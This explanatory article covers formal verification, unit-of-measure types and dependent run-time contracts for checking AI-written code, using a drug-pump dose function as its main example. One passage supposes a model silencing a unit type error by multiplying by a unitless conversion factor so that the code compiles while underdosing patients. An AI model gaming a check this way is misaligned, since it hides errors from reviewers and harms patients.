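# Contracts, units of measure and formal verification for checking AI-written programs

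## What can a machine check about a program without running it on every input?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do. Someone writes the specification in a logical language, a person or a tool produces a proof that the program's code meets it, and a computer checks the proof. Researchers began building tools for this in the 1960s, but for most of the time since, the method took so much work that only a few specialists used it.

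Two lighter techniques serve part of the same aim. Units of measure attach "milligram" or "hour" to the numbers in a program, so a computer can reject arithmetic that mixes up the units. Contracts attach conditions to parts of a program, which a computer can test while the program runs or try to prove beforehand. Both techniques are decades old, but they matter more now because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding tools, write code faster than people can read it.

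### What a test leaves open

Programmers check software mostly by testing it. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the answer the tester expects. This is good evidence about that input, but it is evidence about other inputs only if we assume that the program handles similar inputs in similar ways. That assumption is usually right, which is why testing works as well as it does, but the test doesn't check it.

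Running a program on every input is rarely possible. A function (a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result) with two 32-bit integers as inputs has 2<sup>64</sup> possible input pairs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

The order of events can matter as much as the inputs. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, describes a small program that tracks stock. Its first version of the "reserve" operation checks the stock, refuses if nothing is left, and otherwise subtracts one. This works when customers arrive one at a time. But if two arrive together when one item remains, the program can check the stock for both before subtracting anything. It finds one item each time, then subtracts one for each customer, leaving −1. A tester who didn't think of this order of events would see every test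 pass.

A proof works differently, and the subtraction rule inside the same program is small enough to show how. Given a stock of *n*, the rule returns *n* − 1 if *n* is greater than 0, and *n* otherwise. The claim to check is that a stock of zero or more never becomes negative. Eisele tested the rule on a thousand generated values between zero and ten thousand, and it passed. An argument by cases does better:

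- If *n* is greater than 0, then *n* is at least 1, because it is a whole number. So *n* − 1 is at least 0.
- If *n* is not greater than 0, then *n* must be exactly 0, because the claim concerns only stocks of zero or more. The rule returns 0.

There are no other cases, so the claim holds for every permitted *n*, including values that nobody tried. The argument didn't depend on the value of *n*. It used the text of the rule, which is one line long however many inputs the rule accepts. A machine can check a program in the same way, by reasoning about its text instead of running it on every input.

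However, the proof covers only a single subtraction. The two customers can still drive the stock to −1, because both can check it before either subtracts. Ruling that out requires a claim about every possible order of events. A model checker, a program that explores every state a small model of the system can reach, can check such a claim. Eisele used one alongside the proof.

### Code that arrives faster than people read it

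People have always read code to check some of what tests don't cover. A reviewer who follows a function's logic informally makes the same argument by cases, and sometimes notices a case that no test exercised. This takes time and attention, and because of AI, people now have less of both for each line of code.

In September 2026, AI agents (language models that write, run and edit code with little supervision) drafted more than 40 percent of the changes that programmers proposed on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. In March they drafted 17 percent. Both figures come from GitHub's data, as reported in Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). They count proposed changes, not lines of code, and include only work by agents that GitHub could detect. Nobody has a figure for the whole industry's code. Companies and surveys publish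 shares that measure different things, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains, so averaging them would not give an industry-wide figure.

Code review has not kept up with the code that agents write. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used activity records from about 700 software firms to compare those that adopted coding agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the number of lines written by 30 percent, but reviews then took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study found no statistically significant increase in finished work, and its estimates rule out an increase above 12 percent.

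Reviewers may also not fully understand the changes they approve. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the number deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the Harvard data.

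Asking the model for more tests is of limited help. Eisele observes that an agent can write the code, the tests and the explanation in one conversation, and a misunderstanding in one can appear in all three.

### The basic terms

A *type* is a label that fixes which values something may take and which operations make sense on it. If the stock has the type "whole number", subtracting the word "blue" from it is an error. In many languages the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, finds such errors and stops.

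The compiler's refusal is an example of a *static check*, which examines a program's text before the program runs and covers every future run. A *run-time check* examines actual values during a run, so it covers only that run and can fail only after the program has started. Eisele's program has one, which rejects a negative starting stock when someone supplies it.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, written so that a machine can check code against it. "Stock never becomes negative" is a specification, but a poor one by itself, since a "reserve" operation that refuses every customer would satisfy it. Eisele therefore adds that customers must be able to reserve available stock, that each successful reservation uses one item, and that two customers must never both get the last one. Even a fuller specification can miss what people wanted, and a proof shows only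 whether the program matches the specification. Fedorin (2026) stresses in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether the specification matches its purpose is a separate question.

A specification for a single function usually has two parts. A *precondition* is a condition that the calling code must ensure is true when the function is called. For example, a square-root function may require that its input is not negative. A *postcondition* is a condition that the function must ensure is true when it returns. For the square-root function, the result multiplied by itself must equal the input to within a stated rounding error. A function's preconditions and postconditions together make up its *contract*.

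An *invariant* is a fact that stays true as the program proceeds, such as "stock is zero or more" before and after every reservation. Proofs about loops, the parts of a program that repeat, rely heavily on invariants. For example, a loop might add up a list of prices. Nobody can examine each pass separately, because the list may have any length. A useful invariant here is that the running total equals the sum of the prices read so far. If that is true before the loop starts and after every pass, then the total is right when the loop reaches the end of the list, because every price has been read.

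An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that automatically checks whether any values can make certain logical formulas true. Verification tools use it to search for counterexamples. For the stock rule, a counterexample would be a whole number *n* that is zero or more and for which the rule returns a negative result. If the solver proves that no such number exists, the claim holds. If it finds one, the programmer has a concrete input on which the rule fails. The solver may also stop without an answer.

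Better engineering can make that last outcome rarer but cannot eliminate it. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes two lines of work that developed within this limit. Automatic solvers handle restricted classes of problems without human guidance, while proof assistants accept a much wider range of statements but need someone to supply the proof.

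A *proof assistant* is a system in which people or models write proofs in a formal language and a computer checks every step. Lean and Rocq come up most often in work on AI-written code. In Lean, one can write the stock rule as a program, state that the result is never negative, and give the argument by cases as the proof. A small core program called the *kernel* does the checking, and it accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic.

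Lean is a big piece of software, but anyone who wants to trust a Lean proof has to trust only its small kernel, as Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. Users can also export a proof and run it through separate checkers, two of which have correctness proofs of their own. A clumsy or bizarre proof from a language model is therefore not a problem in itself, because the kernel should reject any wrong step.

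### From cheap checks to full proof

Ordinary types take the least effort of any check in common use, because programmers write them routinely or the compiler infers them. They rule out a large class of mistakes, but they make only coarse distinctions. A weight and a temperature can both be plain numbers, in which case the type checker allows a program to add them.

Unit types are number types that carry a unit, such as mg or hour. The compiler lets a program add milligrams to milligrams but rejects code that adds milligrams to hours. Someone has to attach the right unit to each quantity that enters the program, which is a modest amount of extra work.

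Run-time contracts can express much more, because a condition can be almost anything the program can compute. For example, "after a successful reservation, the stock is exactly one lower than before" is easy to write and test. The checks add a little computing time to every call and, like all run-time checks, cover only the calls that actually happen.

A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition, such as "whole numbers greater than zero". A type checker, typically using an SMT solver, checks these conditions without running the program, so the check covers every run. Programmers have to state their conditions in a form the solver can handle, and sometimes have to rearrange working code before the solver can prove the conditions.

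The most thorough check is a full proof that a program meets a complete specification. It can cover every input and, if the specification includes them, every order of events. Such proofs have taken enormous effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. It also describes an AI agent that produced a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, when a comparable proof had taken the essay's author several months by hand. Results like this have prompted interest in *vericoding*, in which a model generates code together with a machine-checked proof from a formal specification.

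The ranking is rough. A run-time contract can express properties that many refinement type systems cannot, but, like a test, it checks only the inputs the program is run on. A full proof that a program meets a weak specification may establish less than a few well-chosen types.

### A function that sets a drug pump

A hospital infusion pump pushes a drug solution into a patient's vein at a set rate, in millilitres per hour. The doctor's order often comes in quite different units: micrograms of drug, per kilogram of body weight, per minute. Someone has to convert one into the other, and a short function can do it:

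```
def pump_rate(dose, weight, concentration):
    # dose in µg/kg/min, weight in kg, concentration in mg/mL
    # result in mL/h
    return dose * weight * 60 / 1000 / concentration
```

Suppose the order is for 5 µg/kg/min, the patient weighs 70 kg, and each millilitre of solution contains 1.6 mg of the drug. The patient needs 5 × 70 = 350 µg a minute. Multiplying by 60 gives 21,000 µg an hour, and dividing by 1,000 converts that to 21 mg an hour. At 1.6 mg per millilitre, the pump must deliver 21 ÷ 1.6 = 13.125 mL/h.

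The function is one line of arithmetic, and there are still many ways to get it wrong. Five of them are plausible from a person or a model:

- *The missing 60.* The code never converts minutes to hours. It returns 0.219, and the patient receives a sixtieth of the dose.
- *The missing 1,000.* The code never converts micrograms to milligrams. It returns 13,125, a thousand times too much.
- *Zero concentration.* A blank field on a form reaches the function as 0, and the function divides by it. Python halts with an error. Many other languages return "infinity" and carry on.
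- *The silent cap.* Someone adds a line that limits the rate to 10 mL/h, perhaps as a safety measure, and the function gives no warning when the limit applies. It returns 10, so this patient receives about 24 percent less of the drug than the doctor ordered. Patients who need 10 mL/h or less get the right rate.
- *The wrong weight.* The order calls for the patient's actual weight, but the calling code passes the ideal weight, a figure that clinicians estimate from height and sex. If that figure is 60 kg, the function returns 11.25. Its arithmetic is correct.

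## How do units of measure in types catch errors, and which do they miss?

Unit types catch the first two of the five pump errors, the missing 60 and the missing 1,000. They miss the zero concentration and the silent cap, and they catch the wrong weight only if a programmer does some extra work. Andrew Kennedy, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, created the best-known system of this kind. He developed the theory in the 1990s, and Microsoft added the system to its programming language F# in 2008.

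### How the compiler calculates with units

A programmer first declares some base units, such as kg, m and s, which are only names to the compiler. Every other unit is a product of base units raised to whole-number powers. For example, speed is in m<sup>1</sup> s<sup>−1</sup>, and the newton, the unit of force, is kg<sup>1</sup> m<sup>1</sup> s<sup>−2</sup>. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so the compiler can compare two units by comparing their exponents. For a pure number, every exponent is 0.

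F#'s *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the language's specification, gives the rules for arithmetic:

- Addition and subtraction require identical units, and the result has the same unit.
- Multiplication adds the exponents and division subtracts them. Metres divided by seconds gives m<sup>1</sup> s<sup>−1</sup>.
- A square root halves the exponents, so they must all be even.

Functions can be generic, meaning that one definition works for metres, seconds or any other unit. For example, the compiler gives a squaring function the type `float<'u> -> float<'u^2>`, where `float` is the usual type for numbers with a fractional part and `'u` stands for the input's unit.

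Programmers don't have to write a unit on every variable, because the compiler can work out many of them. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) illustrates this with the height of a thrown object, *x* = ½*at*² + *v*₀*t* + *x*₀. Suppose the programmer has given units for *x* (m), *v*₀ (m/s) and *a* (m/s²), but not for *t* or *x*₀. All the terms in the sum must have the same unit as *x*, so *x*₀ is in metres. If *t* has the unit s<sup>*q*</sup>, then *v*₀*t* has the unit m s<sup>*q*−1</sup>. This equals m only if *q* = 1, so *t* is in seconds. The remaining term, ½*at*², has the unit m s<sup>2*q*−2</sup>, which also requires *q* = 1. If the programmer had mistakenly given *a* in m/s, that term would require *q* = ½ while *v*₀*t* still required *q* = 1, and the checker would report an error.

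Some equations between units have many solutions. Kennedy's *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#* gives the example *u*³*v*² = kg⁶, where *u* and *v* are unknown units. One solution is *u* = kg² with *v* a pure number, and another is *v* = kg³ with *u* a pure number. Kennedy's method adapts Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations, to whole-number exponents. It finds the general solution: *u* = *w*<sup>−2</sup> and *v* = *w*³kg³, where *w* can be any unit. A general solution exists whenever the equations have any solution, so the compiler does not have to choose one arbitrarily.

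After checking the units, the compiler erases them, and the program runs on plain numbers. This does not slow the program down, but the program cannot look up or print a number's unit while it runs.

Because of erasure, a unit error doesn't make a program crash, so it has to be defined some other way. In *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure*, Kennedy proposes that a program with correct units behaves the same way whichever units its users choose. For example, suppose a program prints "!" if its first input is smaller than its second. Given 1 kg and 2 kg, it prints "!", and it does the same when those masses are given in pounds, as 2.2 and 4.4. Given 1 kg and 2 seconds, it also prints "!", but it doesn't when the mass is given in pounds, because 2.2 is greater than 2. Kennedy (1997) proved in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* that programs that pass the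 type check always behave the same way when the units are changed.

The same result shows that unit types cannot catch a wrong numerical factor. If a function has the type `float<'u> -> float<'u^2>`, then multiplying its input by *k* must multiply its output by *k*². For positive inputs, the function can only be *c* × *x*² for some constant *c*, but the type does not determine *c*. A function for the area of a triangle that omits the division by 2 therefore passes the type checker, because 2 has no unit.

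### The pump function with units

In F#, the pump function could look like this:

```
[<Measure>] type ug       // microgram
[<Measure>] type mg
[<Measure>] type kg
[<Measure>] type minute
[<Measure>] type hour
[<Measure>] type mL

let minutesPerHour = 60.0<minute/hour>
let ugPerMg = 1000.0<ug/mg>

let pumpRate (dose: float<ug/kg/minute>)
             (weight: float<kg>)
             (concentration: float<mg/mL>) : float<mL/hour> =
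    let perMinute = dose * weight
    let perHour = perMinute * minutesPerHour
    let drug = perHour / ugPerMg
    drug / concentration
```

The last four lines do the same arithmetic as the Python version, and the units cancel along the way:

- `dose * weight` cancels the kilograms and leaves µg/min.
- Multiplying by 60 min/h cancels the minutes and leaves µg/h.
- Dividing by 1,000 µg/mg cancels the micrograms and leaves mg/h.
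- Dividing by the concentration, in mg/mL, cancels the milligrams and leaves mL/h.

The compiler follows only the units, not the numbers. It arrives at mL/h, which matches the declared result, and accepts the function.

If the programmer leaves out the 60, the last line has the type `float<mL/minute>`. The declaration requires `float<mL/hour>`, so the compiler reports a type mismatch and stops. If the programmer leaves out the 1,000 instead, the last line has the unit µg mL/(mg h), and the compiler rejects it too. The surplus µg/mg is the unit of the missing factor, which makes the mistake easy to find. The compiler also rejects a call that passes the weight and the concentration in the wrong order.

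The original Python line would also fail if someone copied it into F# with 60 and 1000 as plain numbers. Its arithmetic is right, but plain numbers don't change the unit of the result. The programmer has to write the conversion factors with their units. Unit definitions in F# contain no conversion constants, as Microsoft's *Units of Measure* explains, so the compiler can't check the factors' values and would accept `6.0<minute/hour>` even though the correct value is 60.

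Unit checking misses the other three pump errors because they don't involve a wrong unit. A concentration of zero is still in mg/mL, a cap of 10 mL/h is still a rate, and actual weight and ideal weight are both in kilograms.

### Dimensions, units and kinds of quantity

A dimension is something measurable, such as mass, length or time, and a unit is a fixed amount of it. Minutes and hours are different units of time. A checker that tracks only dimensions would miss both conversion errors that F# catches. The dose has the dimension mass per mass per time, which simplifies to 1/time. Multiplying by the weight gives mass/time, and dividing by the concentration (mass/volume) gives volume/time. That is the right dimension for a pump rate, even if the code omits the conversion factors 60 and 1,000.

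Checking dimensions is enough when a program uses one system of units throughout (McKeever, 2022). When it mixes systems, many unit libraries convert values automatically, for example by turning yards into metres before adding them to metres. F# rejects the addition and leaves the conversion to the programmer. Early users inside Microsoft asked for automatic conversion less often than Kennedy expected, and he was wary of letting the compiler insert arithmetic that the programmer hadn't written.

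A unit checker cannot tell apart quantities that have the same units. Torque, the turning effect of a force, and work, a form of energy, can both be expressed in newton metres, since a joule is a newton metre. If a program adds a torque to an amount of work, the checker reports no error, though the sum has no physical meaning.

Temperature causes a different problem because its scales don't share a zero point. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. The F# for Fun and Profit tutorial *Units of measure* writes this as `c * 1.8<degF/degC> + 32.0<degF>`. If a programmer forgets to add the 32, the remaining expression still has the unit `degF`, so the compiler accepts it and the program converts 0 °C to 0 °F instead of 32 °F.

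Angles in radians are ratios of two lengths, so they are pure numbers. In F#, the standard function `atan2`, which calculates an angle from two coordinates, returns a number without a unit, so code that expects degrees will accept it. A programmer can define separate units for radians and degrees, but has to attach them to the library's results by hand.

McKeever's remedy for cases like torque and work is to give quantities a name as well as a value and a unit. Two named quantities can be added only if their names match. Adding a named quantity to an unnamed one gives a named result. Otherwise, a program could add an unnamed value to work and then add torque to the total. Multiplying two quantities removes the name because the product is a new kind of quantity, so McKeever proposes that programmers put such multiplications inside functions that declare the name of their result.

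With names, a checker could distinguish actual weight from ideal weight. F# programmers can get much the same effect today by defining two base units, `kgActual` and `kgIdeal`, and giving the dose in micrograms per `kgActual` per minute. The compiler would then reject a call that passes an ideal weight. But this also blocks some legitimate arithmetic. Clinicians sometimes use an "adjusted" weight, the ideal weight plus 40 percent of the difference between actual and ideal. That formula mixes the two kinds of weight on purpose, so a programmer would have to override the check.

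### Mars Climate Orbiter

The standard example of a unit error is the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a ground program calculated the effect of small thruster firings and wrote the results to a file in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds and so underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45, the number of newtons in a pound of force. These small errors built up over the nine-month flight. The spacecraft arrived at an estimated altitude of 57 km, about 170 km lower than planned and below the 80 km minimum it needed to survive.

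Kennedy argued in Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* (2008) that unit checking would in all likelihood have prevented this error. That is plausible, but it depends on where the engineers had put the units. The error crossed from one program to another in a file of plain numbers, which has no types, so each program could have passed its own unit check. To catch the mistake, the routine that wrote the file would have had to accept only newton-seconds, and someone would have had to label the thruster data correctly as pound-seconds. That would have meant building into the code the interface specification that the programmers didn't follow.

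Other checks also failed. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Navigators noticed odd data within about a week of starting to use the files, but they raised it by email instead of through the formal reporting system. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who blamed the failure to look at the system end to end rather than the original error.

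### Units in working scientific code

Danish and colleagues looked for unit errors in a program that people already relied on, the Weather Research and Forecast Model, which has more than half a million lines of Fortran. They extended CamFort, a tool that reads units from comments, so that ordinary compilers can ignore them. It also suggests a small set of variables for the programmer to annotate and infers the rest. The researchers picked files from the weather model, relied on existing comments for many of the units, and used textbooks and papers to fill the gaps. They describe three cases:

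| Code | Lines | Annotations added | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry file and two modules it uses | 82 | 18 | A conversion from grams to micrograms multiplied by 10<sup>−6</sup> instead of 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Ocean layer | 127 | 25 | Contradictory units for intermediate wind-speed values |
| Water vapour | 693 | 28 | A change in kelvins mixed with a change in degrees Celsius |

The first case is plainly a bug, and the researchers reported the second to the developers. The third is harmless because a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius. These cases show that a mature, widely used program can contain unit errors, and 71 annotations were enough to examine about 900 lines. Because the three cases were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how common unit errors are in scientific code.

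Even so, few programmers use unit checking. McKeever summarises an interview survey in which scientific programmers called unit libraries inconvenient because the libraries worked badly with other software, added awkward syntax, slowed programs down by checking units at run time, and required laborious rewrites. F# avoids the slowdown, but Danish and colleagues point out that adding units to one F# function means changing every place that calls it.

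*Learning units-of-measure from scientific code*, by Danish, Allamanis and colleagues, reports that many CamFort users find its unit checking onerous, even though they need to annotate only some variables. People also take time over each annotation and sometimes choose the wrong unit. *Ensuring Spreadsheet Integrity with Model Master* (Paine, 2008) describes a trial of unit checking in a language for describing spreadsheets. Paine found it useful but dropped it, partly because functions became harder to define. A programmer defining a squaring function, for example, had to state how its output unit depended on its input unit. Kennedy's inference solves that problem. Paine also complained that constants needed units, which made programs wordy, and this is still true of F#.

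### Unit errors in code that models write

Language models might change this balance, since they can type the annotations for the programmer. *Text2Model* (Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models get units wrong, as part of a study of chemical reactor simulations. The researchers gave three models written descriptions of 26 reactors, with the quantities in randomly varied units, and asked for programs in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. They counted the errors by hand. The models were GPT-4o, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama that the researchers had trained further on similar examples.

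| Model | Wrong conversions of given values | Conflicting units in equations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 112 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 41 | 0 |

GPT-4o's programs had 63 unit conflicts, such as joules and calories in the same equation. Unit checkers are designed to find such errors, and Dymola, the software for running these programs, has one. But GPT-4o and the original Llama declared most quantities as plain numbers, without units the checker could compare. The retrained Llama consistently used Modelica's built-in types for quantities such as concentration and density, and it produced no unit conflicts. It still made 41 conversion errors. A checker would miss many errors of that kind, because a wrongly converted number can have the right unit attached.

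This is weak evidence about the code that models write today, because the study is small, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the researchers did not measure how many of the errors a unit checker would have stopped. The most useful lesson is probably that whoever sets the task should require unit types, because a model may not use them unprompted.

Requiring units in types doesn't remove the need to read the code. A model that has left out the factor of 60 will get a type error, but it can remove the error by multiplying by `1.0<minute/hour>`. The program then compiles and delivers a sixtieth of the dose. A reviewer still has to check the value of every constant that carries a unit and every place where a plain number is given one. In the pump function, that means checking two constants and the code that reads the dose, weight and concentration from the order.

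## What is a dependent contract, and how is it checked while a program runs?

Unit types don't check the values of numbers, but a contract can. In a dependent contract, the condition on the result refers to the actual arguments, so the contract can require that the returned rate delivers the dose this patient's doctor ordered. While the program runs, extra code tests the condition on every call and raises an error if the condition is false.

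### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer built contracts into Eiffel, a programming language he designed in the 1980s, and called the method "design by contract". *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write preconditions and postconditions, traces the underlying theory to Tony Hoare's work in 1969.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, explains the idea with a courier service in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's duty benefits the other, so the courier, for example, doesn't have to deal with heavier packages. In software, the client is the code that calls a function, and the function is the supplier, like the courier.

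An Eiffel function lists its preconditions after `require` and its postconditions after `ensure`. A postcondition can use `old` to refer to a value from the start of the call. For a function that adds a child to a tree node, the postcondition `child_count = old child_count + 1` means the node must end up with exactly one more child than before.

Contracts also change how programmers write the function itself. Meyer's rule is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the function, but never in both. He objects to the common "defensive" practice of testing for bad inputs in every function, even if the caller has already ruled them out, because redundant tests add code and extra code brings extra bugs. A pump function that requires a concentration above zero should contain no code for handling zero. The caller may not need to test for zero either, if an earlier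 step guarantees a positive value.

### Conditions that depend on the arguments

Eiffel's postconditions could mention a function's arguments. Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen later extended contracts to languages where programs routinely pass functions to other functions, and gave dependent contracts their own notation.

In *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002), a plain function contract has the form A → B, meaning that the argument must satisfy A and the result must satisfy B. Such a contract for a square-root function might require both the argument and the result to be non-negative. This is a weak requirement, because a function that returns 7 for every input would meet it.

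In a dependent contract, the condition on the result, B(*x*), depends on the argument *x*. If *x* satisfies A, the result must satisfy B(*x*). For the square root, B(*x*) can also require the result's square to be within 0.01 of *x*, so a result of 7 fails when *x* is 9.

On each call, the checker does four things:

1. It tests the argument against A.
2. It works out B(*x*) from the argument. This happens before the function runs, so the condition can record the current state for later comparison, much as `old` does in Eiffel.
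3. It runs the function.
4. It tests the result against B(*x*).

The pump function's contract has one precondition and one postcondition:

- *Precondition:* concentration > 0
- *Postcondition:* rate × concentration = dose × weight × 60 / 1000, to within one part in a billion

The left side of the equation is the amount of drug the pump will deliver, and the right side is the amount the doctor ordered, both in milligrams per hour. The equation allows a tolerance of one part in a billion because computers round the results of this kind of arithmetic, so an exact comparison would sometimes reject a correct rate. The tolerance is far larger than the rounding error of ordinary 64-bit numbers, which is around one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, and far too small to matter to a patient.

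In Python, a programmer can enforce the contract with a second function that surrounds the original:

```
def checked_pump_rate(dose, weight, concentration):
    if not concentration > 0:
        raise ContractError("blame the caller")

    rate = pump_rate(dose, weight, concentration)

    delivered = rate * concentration        # mg/h
    ordered = dose * weight * 60 / 1000     # mg/h
    if not abs(delivered - ordered) <= 1e-9 * abs(ordered):
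        raise ContractError("blame pump_rate")
    return rate
```

For the 70 kg patient's order, the correct rate of 13.125 mL/h makes both sides of the equation 21 mg/h, and the check passes. The five pump errors turn out like this:

| Error | Delivered (mg/h) | Ordered (mg/h) | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing 60 | 0.35 | 21 | Function |
| Missing 1,000 | 21,000 | 21 | Function |
| Zero concentration | Function never runs | – | Caller |
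| Silent cap | 16 | 21 | Function |
| Wrong weight | 18 | 18 | None |

A plain contract requiring a positive concentration and a positive rate would catch only the zero concentration, because the capped rate of 10 mL/h and the rates with a missing conversion factor are all positive. The dependent contract misses only the wrong weight, because it checks the result against the weight that the function received. If the caller passes 60 kg by mistake, the contract accepts 18 mg/h, which is correct for that weight.

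This contract still allows a negative dose, because the resulting negative rate satisfies the equation. A fuller contract would also require a positive dose and weight. The postcondition also repeats the function's formula in a rearranged form, so if the same author, human or model, forgets the 1,000 in both places, the check will still pass.

### Blame

When a check fails, the error message names the code responsible, which researchers call *blame*. A broken precondition points to a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition points to a bug in the function. For the pump, an error about zero concentration points to the code that read the order, and an error about the cap points to `pump_rate`. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) applies the same rule to testing in Eiffel, where any failure after a test has passed the precondition is a bug in the function.

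A contract system can blame the wrong code if the contract itself is wrong. If a hospital wants to limit the pump to 10 mL/h, the capped function is correct and the contract is out of date. For this reason, error messages in Racket, a language whose elaborate contract system is based on Findler and Felleisen's work, name the code to blame "assuming the contract is correct".

### Contracts on functions passed as arguments

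Suppose a function `run_pump` controls an infusion whose dose changes over time. Its caller passes it a function `next_dose`, which takes the number of minutes since the start and returns a dose. The contract on `run_pump` requires that the minutes passed to `next_dose` be zero or more, and that the dose it returns be between 0 and 20 µg/kg/min.

The checker can't test the second condition when `run_pump` starts, because it would have to try `next_dose` on every possible minute. Nor can any algorithm decide, for every function, whether it meets such a condition. Findler and Felleisen's solution is to wait. The checker wraps `next_dose` in a new function and gives that to `run_pump` instead:

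```
def wrap(next_dose):
    def wrapped(minute):
        if not minute >= 0:
            raise ContractError("blame run_pump")
        dose = next_dose(minute)
        if not 0 <= dose <= 20:
            raise ContractError("blame run_pump's caller")
        return dose
    return wrapped
```

Each time `run_pump` asks for a dose, the wrapper tests the minute it supplied and the dose that came back.

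The checker blames whichever side supplied the bad value. Normally the caller of `run_pump` is responsible for its arguments, and `run_pump` is responsible for its result. These roles are reversed for `next_dose`, because `run_pump` calls it. If `run_pump` passes it a minute of −1, the checker blames `run_pump`. If `next_dose` returns a dose of 50, the checker blames the code that called `run_pump`, because that code supplied the bad function.

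Findler and Felleisen turn this into a counting rule. Written with arrows, the contract on `run_pump` is:

(minute ≥ 0 → dose from 0 to 20) → result

The function is responsible for a condition if an even number of arrows have it on their left. If the number is odd, the caller is responsible. The condition on the minute is to the left of both arrows, so `run_pump` is responsible for it. The condition on the dose is to the left of only the outer arrow, so the caller is responsible for it. The condition on the result is to the left of no arrows, and zero is even, so `run_pump` is responsible for it. The rule also works when functions take functions that take further functions. An implementation can swap the two names each time it wraps an argument instead of counting arrows.

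Waiting means that an error may appear long after the mistake that caused it. Findler and Felleisen give an example from DrScheme, a programming environment. Extensions can register functions that add panels to the preferences window, but DrScheme calls those functions only when a user opens the window. A dependent contract records the existing panels before each call and checks afterwards that the function has added exactly one panel at the front and left the others in order. If an extension deletes someone else's panel, the checker can trace the error back to where the extension registered its function. Without wrapping, programmers would have to find every call to such a function and add the test by hand.

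### When the contract breaks its own rules

A dependent postcondition can call a function that the caller passed in, and it may do so incorrectly. Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues (2011), in *Correct Blame for Contracts*, illustrate the problem with a tiny program. A function, here named `try_42`, takes another function *f* and returns *f*(42). Its contract has two parts:

- *f* accepts only positive numbers and returns only positive numbers.
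- When `try_42` finishes, *f*(0) must be greater than −1.

The caller passes an *f* that returns its input unchanged. `try_42` calls it with 42, which is allowed, and gets 42 back. Then the checker evaluates the postcondition, which calls *f* with 0. This call breaks the first part of the contract, although neither `try_42` nor its caller has done anything wrong.

There are three ways to handle this:

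- *Lax* checking doesn't wrap *f* inside the postcondition. The call returns 0, which is greater than −1, so the program returns 42 and the misuse goes unnoticed.
- *Picky* checking wraps *f* inside the postcondition too. It detects the misuse but blames `try_42`, which never supplied the 0.
- *Indy* checking also detects the misuse, but it treats the contract as an independent party and blames the contract.

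Lax checking makes sense if both sides have already made sure the contract is sound. Otherwise it can hide mistakes. Picky and indy checking always detect the same errors and differ only in whom they blame. In another of the paper's examples, picky checking blames the caller for a mistake in the contract. Dimoulas and colleagues argue that a checker should blame a party only if that party controlled the flow of the bad value into the failed check. They proved that indy checking always meets this standard and picky checking does not.

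Racket offers both lax and indy contracts. Alexis King's mailing-list thread *->i applies contract projections multiple times?* (2016) includes an example in which a contract passes a word to a function that accepts only integers. The lax version produces an error about adding something that isn't a number, with no mention of the contract. The indy version reports that the function "broke its own contract". Findler explains in the thread that indy checking has to apply some checks twice, once to catch misuse by the contract and once to catch misuse by the function. The extra work seems worthwhile when a model writes both the code and the contract, because wrong blame could lead a person or a model to change a function that was already correct.

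### What the checks cost

Checking the pump contract takes about as much arithmetic as computing the rate. That extra work hardly matters for a calculation that runs when someone enters an order. In other programs, the slowdown from checking contracts ranges from negligible to prohibitive.

Simple preconditions can be checked with little slowdown. Google switched on checks of this kind in the C++ standard library, which, for example, stop a program from reading the eleventh item of a ten-item list. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), the checks slowed its services by an average of 0.30 percent and uncovered more than 1,000 bugs. The rate of segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by invalid memory access, fell by 30 percent as programmers fixed what the checks had found. *C++26* (2026) explains that the 2026 version of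 the language standardises checks like these as the first use of its new contracts feature.

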